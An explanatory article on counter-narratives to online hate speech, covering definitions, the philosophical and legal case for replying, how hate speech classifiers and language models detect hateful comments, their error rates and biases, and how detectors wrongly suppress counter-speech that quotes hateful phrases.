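# Using hate speech detection to generate or suppress counter-narratives

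## What counter-narratives are and why people propose them

A counter-narrative is an informed, non-aggressive written reply to a hateful comment. Charities and volunteer groups write these replies on social media, and computer scientists now build software that writes them too. Supporters propose them as an alternative to deleting the comment or suspending its author's account, the usual measures. Someone must first find the hateful comments, and large platforms do this with classifiers, which are models that score each text or label it as hateful or not hateful. A classifier can trigger a reply, but it can also remove one by mistake, because people who object to a slander often repeat it.

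### The terms

Hate speech attacks people because of a group they belong to or seem to belong to, such as a religion or a nationality. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition, and adds that no legally binding one exists and that hate speech need not be illegal. Other definitions are narrower. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a large collection of hateful comments paired with replies, cites a UNESCO definition that covers only expressions advocating incitement to harm. That could exclude an insult such as calling a nation lazy. *Hateful Counterspeech* describes a dispute among lawyers and philosophers over whether hate speech includes attacks on dominant groups or only attacks on vulnerable ones. Platforms decide from day to day what counts as hate speech using their own "community standards",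 according to *Countering hate speech* (Media and Peacebuilding Project, 2021).

Detection systems often look for abusive comments, which are a broader category than hate speech and may be insulting, threatening or hateful. Calling a stranger an idiot is abusive, but it isn't hate speech unless the insult has to do with the stranger's group.

The Dangerous Speech Project, an American research group, defines counter-speech as "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it", a definition that appears in The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*. The response can take any tone, so an insult thrown back at the author qualifies. A reply that fails also qualifies under the definition in *Counterspeech*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), which requires only that the speaker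 intend to prevent harm. Some researchers use the word more broadly. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, list work that includes clicking "dislike" and flagging a comment to the platform, which overlaps with the removal that counter-speech is supposed to replace.

Social scientists and computer scientists use "counter-narrative" differently. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviews 90 papers from both fields. In social science the word often means planned communication in a political or military setting, or a story that challenges a whole outlook, and it appears mostly in work on preventing violent extremism. A counter-narrative in this sense could be a film, and it need not answer a particular person. Computer scientists mean a short text that answers one comment, and many of them use "counter-narrative" and "counter-speech"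 interchangeably.

Computer scientists' use of the term owes a good deal to the CONAN paper, which describes counter-narratives as "informed textual responses" in its abstract and recommends non-negative, fact-based feedback in its introduction. More than 100 staff at three European NGOs wrote the replies. They followed their organisations' rules, which prohibited abusive language, favoured credible evidence and included a warning that sarcasm can antagonise. A recent survey, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), still uses similar wording, describing a successor to CONAN as favouring "informed, non-aggressive responses".

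In an invented example, someone comments under a local news story, "People from Northland only move here to live off our taxes." A counter-narrative might be, "Most people who came here from Northland have jobs, and they pay the same taxes you do. The council publishes the figures. Have you seen something that points the other way?" The reply "Only a moron would believe that" is counter-speech but not a counter-narrative, because it is insulting. The polite reply wouldn't be a counter-narrative either if the council published no such figures, because it would be civil but uninformed.

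Even a true and civil reply may address only part of the harm of hate speech. Cepollaro and colleagues distinguish the harm of false belief from the harm of bad feeling. Data can correct the belief that all Muslims support terrorism without reducing the stigma against them. A joke at the speaker's expense or a word of solidarity might do more to reduce that stigma. Choosing fact-based replies therefore prioritizes correcting false beliefs over reducing stigma.

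### The "more speech" doctrine

The idea of answering speech with speech is much older than social media. It is usually traced to an opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court in *Whitney v. California* (1927). California had convicted Anita Whitney under a law against "criminal syndicalism" after she attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". The National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)* reprints the passage, in which Brandeis also allowed repression in an emergency. He voted to uphold Whitney's conviction, partly because there was evidence of a conspiracy to commit serious crimes.

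The Court later made his view the law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it held that government may generally restrict only speech that is directed to immediate lawless action and likely to cause it. David Hudson, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, follows the doctrine through later cases, including *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which struck down a law against lying about military honours. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in that case that the remedy for false speech is true speech.

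People who apply Brandeis's argument to social media tend to overlook two things. His argument depends on there being time for discussion, and a discussion that takes weeks can't stop a mob that forms in an afternoon. He was also limiting what a government may punish, so his argument can shape the attitude of a company deciding whether to delete a comment, or a user deciding whether to answer one, but it hardly gives them a rule. It doesn't give them evidence that counter-speech works, either. *Counterspeech* (Buerger, 2024), a review of the research, remarks that neither Brandeis nor the platform executives who recommend counter-speech cite any basis for saying that it works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Truth drives out lies and other misinformation* states more bluntly that there has never been solid evidence that more speech tends to lead people from falsehood to truth.

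### The case for replying

The CONAN paper makes its case in a few paragraphs. Spelled out, and with later work added, the argument has five premises:

1. Removal takes down lawful speech, and it misses hate that breaks no rule.
2. A reply leaves speech free.
3. A reply changes authors, bystanders or targets for the better.
4. People cannot write enough replies by hand.
5. Machines can write them acceptably.

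Premises 1 to 3 support replying to hate speech, whoever does it. Premises 4 and 5 are needed only to argue for using software, so someone can consistently accept the case for replying and still oppose using software for it.

Critics say that removing hate speech takes down both too much and too little. The CONAN paper, by Chung and colleagues, says that deletion and suspension invite charges of censorship and "overblocking", which means taking down more than the rules require. Obermaier and colleagues stress that a great deal of hostile content is legal and can still do severe harm. European Union law pushes platforms to remove illegal content once someone reports it, and gives them one hour to take down terrorist content after an official order. Lawful hate is mostly left to the platforms' own terms, and in the United States the big platforms have been cutting back on professional moderators.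 The claim that removal is inadequate is hard to refute, because a platform that tightens or loosens its rules trades one problem for the other, and it would need nearly perfect judgement to avoid both.

A reply leaves speech free in the sense that the original comment stays up, but *A Republican Conception of Counterspeech* (2023) argues that counter-speech can itself undermine freedom by contributing to social punishment. One courteous reply hardly punishes anyone, but forty within an hour from automated accounts might. Leaving the comment up can also discourage other people from speaking. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which people who witness hate speech withdraw from online debate for fear of becoming the next victim.

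Chung and colleagues' 2023 review lists three aims for counter-narratives, each for a different reader: to persuade people who post hate speech that they are wrong or out of line, to keep bystanders from adopting the hateful view, and to show targets that they are not alone. Influencing bystanders is the more common aim. A reply may achieve one aim without the others, such as comforting the person under attack without changing the attacker's mind. The CONAN paper described counter-narratives as "considered as the most effective approach" to hate speech, which was a stronger claim than it could support. It cited two works, one of which, by the paper's own account, studied Facebook through a simulation.

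Experiments on counter-narratives may also measure the wrong outcome. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech harms its targets by taking away their assurance that they count as equal members of society. If he is right, a good reply restores that assurance. Cepollaro and colleagues point out that experiments tend to measure whether hateful posts became rarer or less prominent. A drop in posts might mean that the people posting them reconsidered, or only that they went elsewhere, and neither shows how the targets feel.

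The shortage of human writers is better documented. The NGO staff who wrote for CONAN worked in sessions of about three hours, because a pilot had found that they were too tired to produce usable replies after that. Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had also intervened. This shortage does not by itself justify machine-written replies, since another remedy is to make it easier for witnesses to respond.

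Whether machines can write replies "acceptably" depends on how the text is used. Rieger and Haim distinguish between software that helps a person compose a reply, software that replies by itself, and software that mediates a conversation between opponents. An attentive editor can fix a wrong figure in a draft, but the same error becomes misinformation if it is posted under a thousand comments without anyone checking it. Rieger and Haim consider help for human writers the most promising of these uses and think the evidence does not yet support the hopes for full automation.

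### Objections of principle

Philosophers have mostly discussed counter-speech with human speakers in mind. Their objections would stand even if every reply were well written.

Perhaps the most familiar complaint is that the duty to answer hate speech tends in practice to fall unfairly on its targets. Cepollaro and colleagues describe a double disadvantage, in which targets must attend more closely to speech that hurts them and then spend effort limiting the damage it does to others. They may also lack the standing to be taken seriously. One proposed solution is to share the duty among everyone who can safely speak up, without requiring anyone to sacrifice their basic interests. Another is to assign it to the state. *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?* (Lepoutre, 2019) credits this idea to Corey Brettschneider and Katharine Gelber, who want politicians to denounce hateful statements,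 schools to teach against them, and the state to fund civil rights groups that reply.

Software seems to offer a third answer, since it relieves people of the labour and a program isn't hurt by reading abuse. It is much less clear that a program has the standing to reply. If a reply is meant to assure someone that their fellow citizens regard them as an equal, the assurance seems worth rather little when no citizen wrote it.

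A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of language. Mary Kate McGowan compares answering oppressive speech to trying to "unring a bell". As Lepoutre reconstructs her reasoning, every remark changes what people can say next without seeming out of place, and some of these changes are easier to make than to reverse. Suppose a public figure says that the members of some group are lazy parasites, and someone answers that they are not. The conversation is now even more plainly about whether they are parasites. Robert Simpson's explanation is that mentioning an association makes it salient, and denying it makes it more so. On Waldron's account, this attention already injures the group, because its equal standing has become a topic for debate. Having the state reply makes this worse, because its speech is the most prominent.

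Lepoutre's answer is "positive" counter-speech, which states something true that is incompatible with the claim, without mentioning the claim itself. "Negative" counter-speech repeats the claim in order to deny it. His example of the positive form is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which set out a vision of equality instead of rebutting racist stereotypes one by one. The invented reply about Northland also takes this approach. It opens with people who have jobs and doesn't repeat the claim that Northlanders live off taxes.

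How much this matters is unsettled. Lepoutre relies on studies of misinformation, including one in which people who had read a flyer of vaccine myths and facts became more likely to mistake the myths for facts. Cepollaro and colleagues cite more recent evidence that such backfire effects, where a correction does the opposite of what was intended, are often exaggerated, but that evidence comes from experiments on fact-checking and may not carry over to hate speech. Fraser (2023) disputes the salience explanation and shows that rival explanations lead to different advice on how to word a reply, so anyone who designs replies is relying on one of these theories, perhaps without knowing it.

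Some people think certain speech should simply be removed. Hardly anyone disagrees when the speech is a threat or incitement, and Brandeis's exception for emergencies covers many of these cases. The disagreement is over hate speech that does its harm slowly. Waldron thinks the injury to dignity justifies legal restrictions. Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, accepts that there is an injury but denies that a ban follows from it, and argues that the right kind of counter-speech is a better way to block the harm. He calls this a "pessimistic defense". Hudson describes critics who reply that minorities often cannot get a hearing, so a remedy that depends on being heard is of little use to them.

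Argument alone won't settle whether to answer hate speech or restrict it, because that depends on how well replies work. Cepollaro and colleagues say that restrictions become hard to justify if replies limit harm equally well, and that the case for more speech collapses if replies generally fail or backfire.

### Replying, removing and the steps in between

Replying to some comments is compatible with removing others. Lepoutre says that his defence of counter-speech does not commit him to opposing legal bans, and notes that many supporters of bans also give counter-speech a role. A platform could delete threats, answer prejudiced claims that are lawful, and downrank other hostile comments, showing them to fewer people without deleting them. But these measures interfere with one another. If a moderator deletes a comment after someone has answered it, the answer either disappears too or remains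 without the comment it was answering.

Obermaier and colleagues divide human counter-speech into four phases: noticing the hate, deciding to act, composing and posting a response, and handling the aftermath. For a system that involves software, it is more useful to separate composing from posting, which gives this sequence: detect, decide, write, send.

To detect hate speech, a classifier scores each comment, and the system acts on scores above a chosen threshold. Errors at this stage affect the later ones, so someone who posted a harmless comment may receive a lecture on prejudice. Next, a person or a rule determines whether to reply to the comment, remove it, do both or do neither. The reply may be a fixed text sent unchanged to many people, or a person or language model may write one for the particular comment. Finally, a volunteer who has read the reply may post it under their own name,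 or a bot may post it without any human having seen it.

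## How hateful comments are detected, and how often detectors err

The first step in building a hate speech classifier is for annotators to label several thousand comments as hateful or not hateful, following written guidelines. Often three people read each comment so that a majority vote can settle disagreements. The developers train a model on most of the labelled comments and test it on the rest. The model learns the annotators' idea of hate speech, including their mistakes.

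### From labelled comments to a score

The simplest models turn a comment into a list of numbers, multiply each number by a weight, and add the results to get a score. In older systems the numbers are word counts, adjusted so that rare words count for more. Newer systems use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Training adjusts the weights until the hateful examples mostly score high and the harmless ones mostly score low. These models need little computing power, and *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) still includes one based on word counts in its comparison.

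A second approach is to fine-tune a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Its developers have already trained it on a lot of ordinary text, and fine-tuning continues that training on labelled comments. Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, did this for Turkish with two transformers and two existing collections of posts, which supplied about 9,000 and 11,000 training examples. Each model went through its collection five times. The twenty training runs took about 1.8 hours in total on a single graphics processor, so the computing is much easier than getting people to label 20,000 posts.

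Another option is to prompt a large language model instead of training a classifier. Metin and Keküllüoğlu gave GPT-4.1 a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no with a short justification. This makes the definition quick to change, but the model's earlier training also affects what it labels as hate. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites several studies in which different language models classified the same content very differently.

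Some developers combine the two methods by having a language model label the comments used to train a smaller classifier. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which used TikTok comments about immigration, classifiers trained this way did better overall than one trained on human labels. But they wrongly flagged four to five times as many comments about border control as would be expected from that topic's share of the comments, compared with 2.4 times as many for the classifier trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments dealt with border control, so this is weak evidence at best.

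Transformers and large language models now dominate the research. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, and 55.4% of them used one or the other, according to a summary by Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*

Most trained classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, so whoever runs the system can raise or lower the threshold for flagging a comment. A prompted language model often gives only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust.

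### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more comments, which raises recall but usually lowers precision, because many of the extra comments are harmless. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which is low whenever either is low.

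Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all comments that are hateful before any filtering. Let r be the recall, π the base rate and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags. Then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all comments that are both hateful and flagged. The denominator adds those that are harmless and flagged.

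Suppose a site receives a million comments, of which 1% are hateful, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It catches 8,000 of the 10,000 hateful comments. It also flags 2% of the 990,000 harmless ones, which makes 19,800 false alarms. Precision is 8,000 out of 27,800, or about 29%. The same classifier looks excellent on a test set that is half hateful:

| Base rate | Hateful comments caught, per million | False alarms, per million | Precision |
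|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| 0.29% | 2,320 | 19,942 | 10% |

If 1% of comments were hateful and recall stayed the same, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,100 harmless comments to reach 90% precision.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this problem. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, only three of which were hateful. GPT-4o found one of the three, missed the other two, and flagged one harmless post, a satire of Islamophobic reasoning. Its accuracy was 97.7%, the same as a program would have scored by answering "not hateful" every time.

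A correct total can be just as misleading. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the language model Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in a collection were hateful. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the total. By the formula, Zephyr's precision on that collection was 68%. If only 1% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have given a precision under 3%.

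The base rate also affects what a score means. For most of the past decade, the standard tool for scoring comments was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about 4% in a stream where one comment in a hundred is toxic, and a score of 0.99 would mean 50%.

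### Performance on ordinary comments

Most published results come from collections that researchers enriched with hateful examples, often by searching for slurs, because a random sample contains so few. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead used random samples of all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four English-speaking countries. Three annotators read every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

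They then ran publicly available classifiers, two small language models and Perspective on these tweets. They measured average precision, which is a classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. It was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written to probe known weaknesses, and 40% on existing academic datasets. It was 9.4% on the random tweets. That is still far better than guessing, which would give an average precision equal to the base rate. But no threshold brought both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

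HateDay's samples contain few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya), so its figures for single countries are uncertain. The language models it tested were small ones from 2024, so its results may not reflect how well today's detectors perform.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, partly fixes both. It covers 540,000 tweets from the same day, labelled according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, and also tests GPT-5.1. The average base rate was only 0.29%. This average and the earlier one cover different sets of languages and countries, and may use different definitions, so any single base rate is only a rough guide. The detection results were much the same. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 found most of the hate only with very low precision.

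The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. At the average base rate, people could read 32,000 out of a million tweets and find roughly 1,450 hateful ones, about one in every 22. But in HateDay, catching more than 80% of the hateful tweets required people to read at least 10% of the day's tweets, or 5.1 million tweets in English.

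Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful tweets were still up five months after posting, and they conclude that staffing explains this more than technology does. In their simulation, the moderators Twitter reported employing would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by early engagement. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost around 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. These estimates are for moderators who only decide whether a tweet breaks a rule, and people who also had to write replies would get through far fewer tweets.

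Perspective did best in most of the HateDay languages, but its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and won't help users move to another service. After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to check old results, which were already unstable because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring the same prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

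Replacing one detector with another can change the results. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built the hateful ones from templates so that they could change the group and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, and most added a call to exclude or harm the group. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's averaged 0.42.

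Some of this gap is only a difference in scale. Mistral's service flagged sentences above a score of 0.629 and OpenAI's above roughly 0.40, so the same score means different things in each. But Mistral's service scored sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03, a difference that rescaling can't explain. Mistral's scores apparently reflected the group mentioned, and OpenAI's the positive sentiment. Most of the seven systems date from 2024 and the exact numbers will have changed, but a site that switches supplier should still expect to flag different comments.

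### Where the errors come from

The largest group of false alarms is plain rudeness. "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" doesn't attack anyone's religion or origin, but it shares its vocabulary and tone with tweets that do. In the 2026 follow-up by Tonneau and colleagues, such offensive tweets made up 38% of those scoring in the top 0.5%. In HateDay they outnumbered hate speech by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so even a classifier that mislabels only a small share of them will produce many false alarms. Test sets can hide this problem. One of the Turkish collections that Metin and Keküllüoğlu used has a separate "offensive" label, and they dropped those posts so that the classifier only had to separate hateful posts from harmless ones. That is reasonable for studying sarcasm, but it removes the posts that cause the most false alarms on a real site.

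Detectors also wrongly flag people who mention hateful words without endorsing them. In one high-scoring HateDay tweet, a user asked whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Counter-speech that quotes what it opposes is prone to the same error.

Implicit hate causes the opposite error. Classifiers can miss it because it conveys contempt through hints, coded terms, metaphor or irony instead of slurs. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) notes that even a simple classifier can handle a coded expression once it has become public knowledge. Remarks that depend on context are harder to detect. Vergani reports that only 30.4% of the 56 studies in Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's review fully addressed implicit hate.

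The two main kinds of detector fail differently on irony. Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, and labelled each for hate and for sarcasm. In one hateful entry, under a heading about Syrians "invading" a beach, someone writes sarcastically that these people are our brothers and that the war has tired them out, and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The fine-tuned transformers detected 66% to 82% of the hateful entries without sarcasm, but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic ones. All four combinations of model and training data missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries.

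GPT-4.1 kept a recall of 82% on the sarcastic entries, but its precision fell from 83% to 57%, which implies that it flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries. Many of these were probably political jibes, which the researchers found both language models tended to misread. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless entries that weren't sarcastic. The entries came from discussions where hostility was likely, so ordinary comments should be easier to classify. But if one comment in a hundred on a site is hateful, a false-positive rate anywhere near a quarter would mean that harmless comments far outnumber hateful ones among those flagged.

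Missing context leads detectors both to flag harmless comments and to miss hateful ones. One tweet in HateDay reads, "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". It could be an insult or a report, and only the tweet it replies to would show which. Giving the classifier more context sometimes helps. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier studies in which article titles or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. It also cites studies in which generic extra context made no difference or made detection worse, presumably because most of what surrounds a comment is irrelevant to it.

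Information about the speaker can change how a detector labels a text. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added markers of a speaker's ethnicity or dialect to texts and found that language models sometimes reversed their labels. The rate of reversal varied by ethnicity and was lower for larger models. A person might reasonably read a slur differently when a member of the targeted group uses it, but a detector that responds to dialect in general will treat some speakers worse than others without that justification.

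Detectors do worse in smaller languages, though a shortage of data only partly explains this. In HateDay, the best system for each language averaged 23.1% average precision on European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English has more labelled data than any other language but scored only 10.1%. Across the twelve languages and countries, Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance. Performance did correlate strongly (0.76) with how well the groups covered in academic datasets matched the groups that people attacked. For instance, English datasets contain little political hate, while English-language Twitter contains a lot. Twelve data points can't establish a cause, however, and many definitions of hate speech don't treat political parties as a protected group, so a classifier that ignores "Greens are vermin" may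 be working as trained.

Many people also mix languages in one post, such as Hindi and English, and detectors built for one language perform poorly on such posts. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* warns that translating everything into English first can lose the cultural reference that made a remark hateful. For Bangla, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) prefers a smaller model trained on Bangla text to general language models. It cites F1 scores of around 0.70 for general models on implicit hate, but those scores come from a 2024 study and probably understate how well current models perform.

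Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between annotators, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's three annotators reached 0.755 for hate speech before they discussed their differences. In HateDay, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but agreement is easy on most tweets because they are obviously harmless. Classifiers disproportionately missed the hateful tweets on which annotators had disagreed. When two of three annotators call a comment hateful, a classifier that agrees with the third is marked wrong, and better engineering can do little to prevent such errors.

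### What a reply system needs besides a verdict

A moderator can delete a comment knowing only that it is hateful, but someone who wants to answer it needs to know whom it attacks, what it implies about them, and whether it makes a factual claim that evidence could contradict. The invented comment about Northland attacks people from there and implies that they are idle. It also makes a factual claim, that they come for benefits and don't work, which could be checked against employment figures. "Northlanders are vermin" has a target and a stereotype but no factual claim, so a reply based on statistics would not address it.

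Some datasets record part of this. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* describes one in English, French and Arabic whose labels cover the target group, the attribute under attack (such as ethnicity or gender) and whether the attack is direct. Another dataset, HateXplain, records the target community and the words that led annotators to their verdict. In a format called social bias frames, annotators write out the stereotype a comment implies. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), work with these frames showed that offensive language often relies on implied stereotypes rather than slurs. These schemes largely omit a comment's factual claim, which an informed reply depends on most.

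A language model can fill in all three items when asked, but it can get each one wrong. If it identified the target correctly 95% of the time, the stereotype 85% and the claim 80%, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right for about 65% of the comments. Irony makes the task harder because a reply system has to work out what a sarcastic writer meant, as the annotators of the Turkish entries did before labeling them. A system that took the entry about the beach literally might reply that the Syrians do deserve a rest.

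## How detection suppresses counter-narratives

People who answer a hateful comment often repeat some of its words, so a classifier may flag both the comment and the reply. If the comment was subtle and the reply was blunt, it may flag only the reply. This suppression is accidental, but people can also use detection deliberately to find critics and silence them.

### Using a phrase and mentioning it

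*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between using and mentioning words to hate speech. The paper illustrates use with "Bananas have a peel", which is about the fruit, and mention with "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which is about the word. Similarly, "Northlanders are parasites" uses a hateful phrase, while "Anyone who thinks Northlanders are parasites should meet my neighbours" mentions the phrase in order to reject it.

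A classifier based on word counts adds the same amount to the score for "parasites" whether a comment calls people parasites or rejects that claim. An opening such as "Anyone who thinks" adds almost nothing, because it is common in all sorts of comments. A transformer uses context and can learn that one phrase reverses another, but it needs training examples of comments that reject hate and that annotators have labelled harmless. Developers often ask annotators whether a text contains hateful language, so annotators may label a reply hateful because it quotes a slur.

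Harmful statements and the replies to them overlap considerably in wording. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies to them, and the longest run of text shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. In *Just Collect, Don't Filter*, Möhle, Orlikowski and Cimiano (2023) searched German tweets for about 11,000 abusive keywords. Counter-speech made up 14.4% of the tweets this method marked as abusive, compared with 10.4% of the whole sample. The difference is modest and only one person labelled the tweets, but it suggests that filtering by abusive words catches counter-speech more often than random selection would.

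*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether detection systems mistake counter-speech for hate. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 NGOs, several of whom worried that moderation systems made this error. They then wrote 173 sentences that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful", and 141 that refer to it more loosely, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." They ran these and other sentences through two commercial systems and two versions of BERT, an early transformer.

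| System | Hateful sentences it flagged | Counter-speech quoting hate that it left alone | Counter-speech referring to hate that it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 89.5% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| BERT, first training set | 75.5% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| BERT, second training set | 65.5% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Of the four systems, Perspective caught the most hate but also wrongly flagged the most counter-speech. SiftNinja left most counter-speech alone only because it flagged very little of anything. The tests were run in December 2020 and January 2021. Their sentences averaged about nine words, so the hateful phrase made up much of each one, whereas a real counter-narrative usually has more harmless text around the phrase. The results show that the error was severe on short sentences, but they don't measure how often platforms flagged real replies.

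Gligorić and colleagues tested counter-narratives written by experts. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of them as hateful and GPT-4 flagged 8.9%. The percentages fit a sample of about 90 replies, which would mean GPT-4 made roughly eight mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether a hateful phrase was used or only mentioned, it mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. They repeated both tests on replies to misinformation. Across the two kinds of reply, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of those where it had mistaken a mention for a use and 4.5% of the others. This is consistent with that confusion causing the false alarms, although some replies may be harder to classify on any question.

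In the misinformation test, the replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged were more likely to contain "please" and "correct", while those it did not flag were more likely to contain "fake", "lying" and "lies". This complicates the advice to be polite, although many of the flagged replies were also about vaccines, so tone may not be the whole explanation. Still, a model that relies on signs of strong disapproval could easily miss the mild disapproval in a counter-narrative.

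They tested a longer prompt as a remedy. It defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples, and called for step-by-step reasoning. The share of counter-narratives that GPT-4 flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share of hateful statements it caught also fell, from 80.0% to 77.6%. Using only the examples or only the instruction reduced the share of counter-narratives flagged to about 5%.

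This looks like a good trade, but whether it is depends on how many hateful comments and counter-narratives a site receives. If hateful comments outnumbered counter-narratives by ten to one, the longer prompt would save about seven counter-narratives for every 24 additional hateful comments it missed.

### Audits since 2025

Commercial moderation services were still flagging counter-speech as hate speech in 2024. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, and sorted 928 false positives by hand. Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives. These percentages don't measure how likely a service is to flag a given counter-narrative. That likelihood could be high even though the percentages are small, because counter-speech is rare.

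In the audit, descriptive statements about a group made up 9% to 35% of false positives, depending on the service, and neutral sentences flagged because they named the group made up another 6% to 27%. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. Lepoutre's "positive" counter-speech, which states a truth without repeating the slander, avoids the problem of mention but can still be flagged for naming a group, since a reply that gives facts about Muslims or Jews generally has to name them.

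The problem persists in newer language models, according to Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models one moderation rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording but exempted words that were quoted, joking or incidental, unless they were severe or dominated the text. The models often flagged exempt words anyway. On a large collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that broke this rule, but only 63% of its verdicts were correct, so most of its errors were false alarms.

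A second rule concerned the commenter's intention and excluded quotation, criticism and reporting, so it should suit counter-speech better. On the same comments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 91%, but it found only 33% of those with harmful intent. On another dataset it found 90% of such comments, so a site would have to test the rule on its own comments before relying on it. The study based its correct answers on scores assigned by GPT-4.1, so some apparent errors may be GPT-4.1's own. It also used comments of all kinds, not counter-speech in particular.

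### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Dialect also affects what classifiers flag. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical (2026)*, a review, summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on popular datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The models had learned this from their labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Another 2019 study trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them. In later work by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

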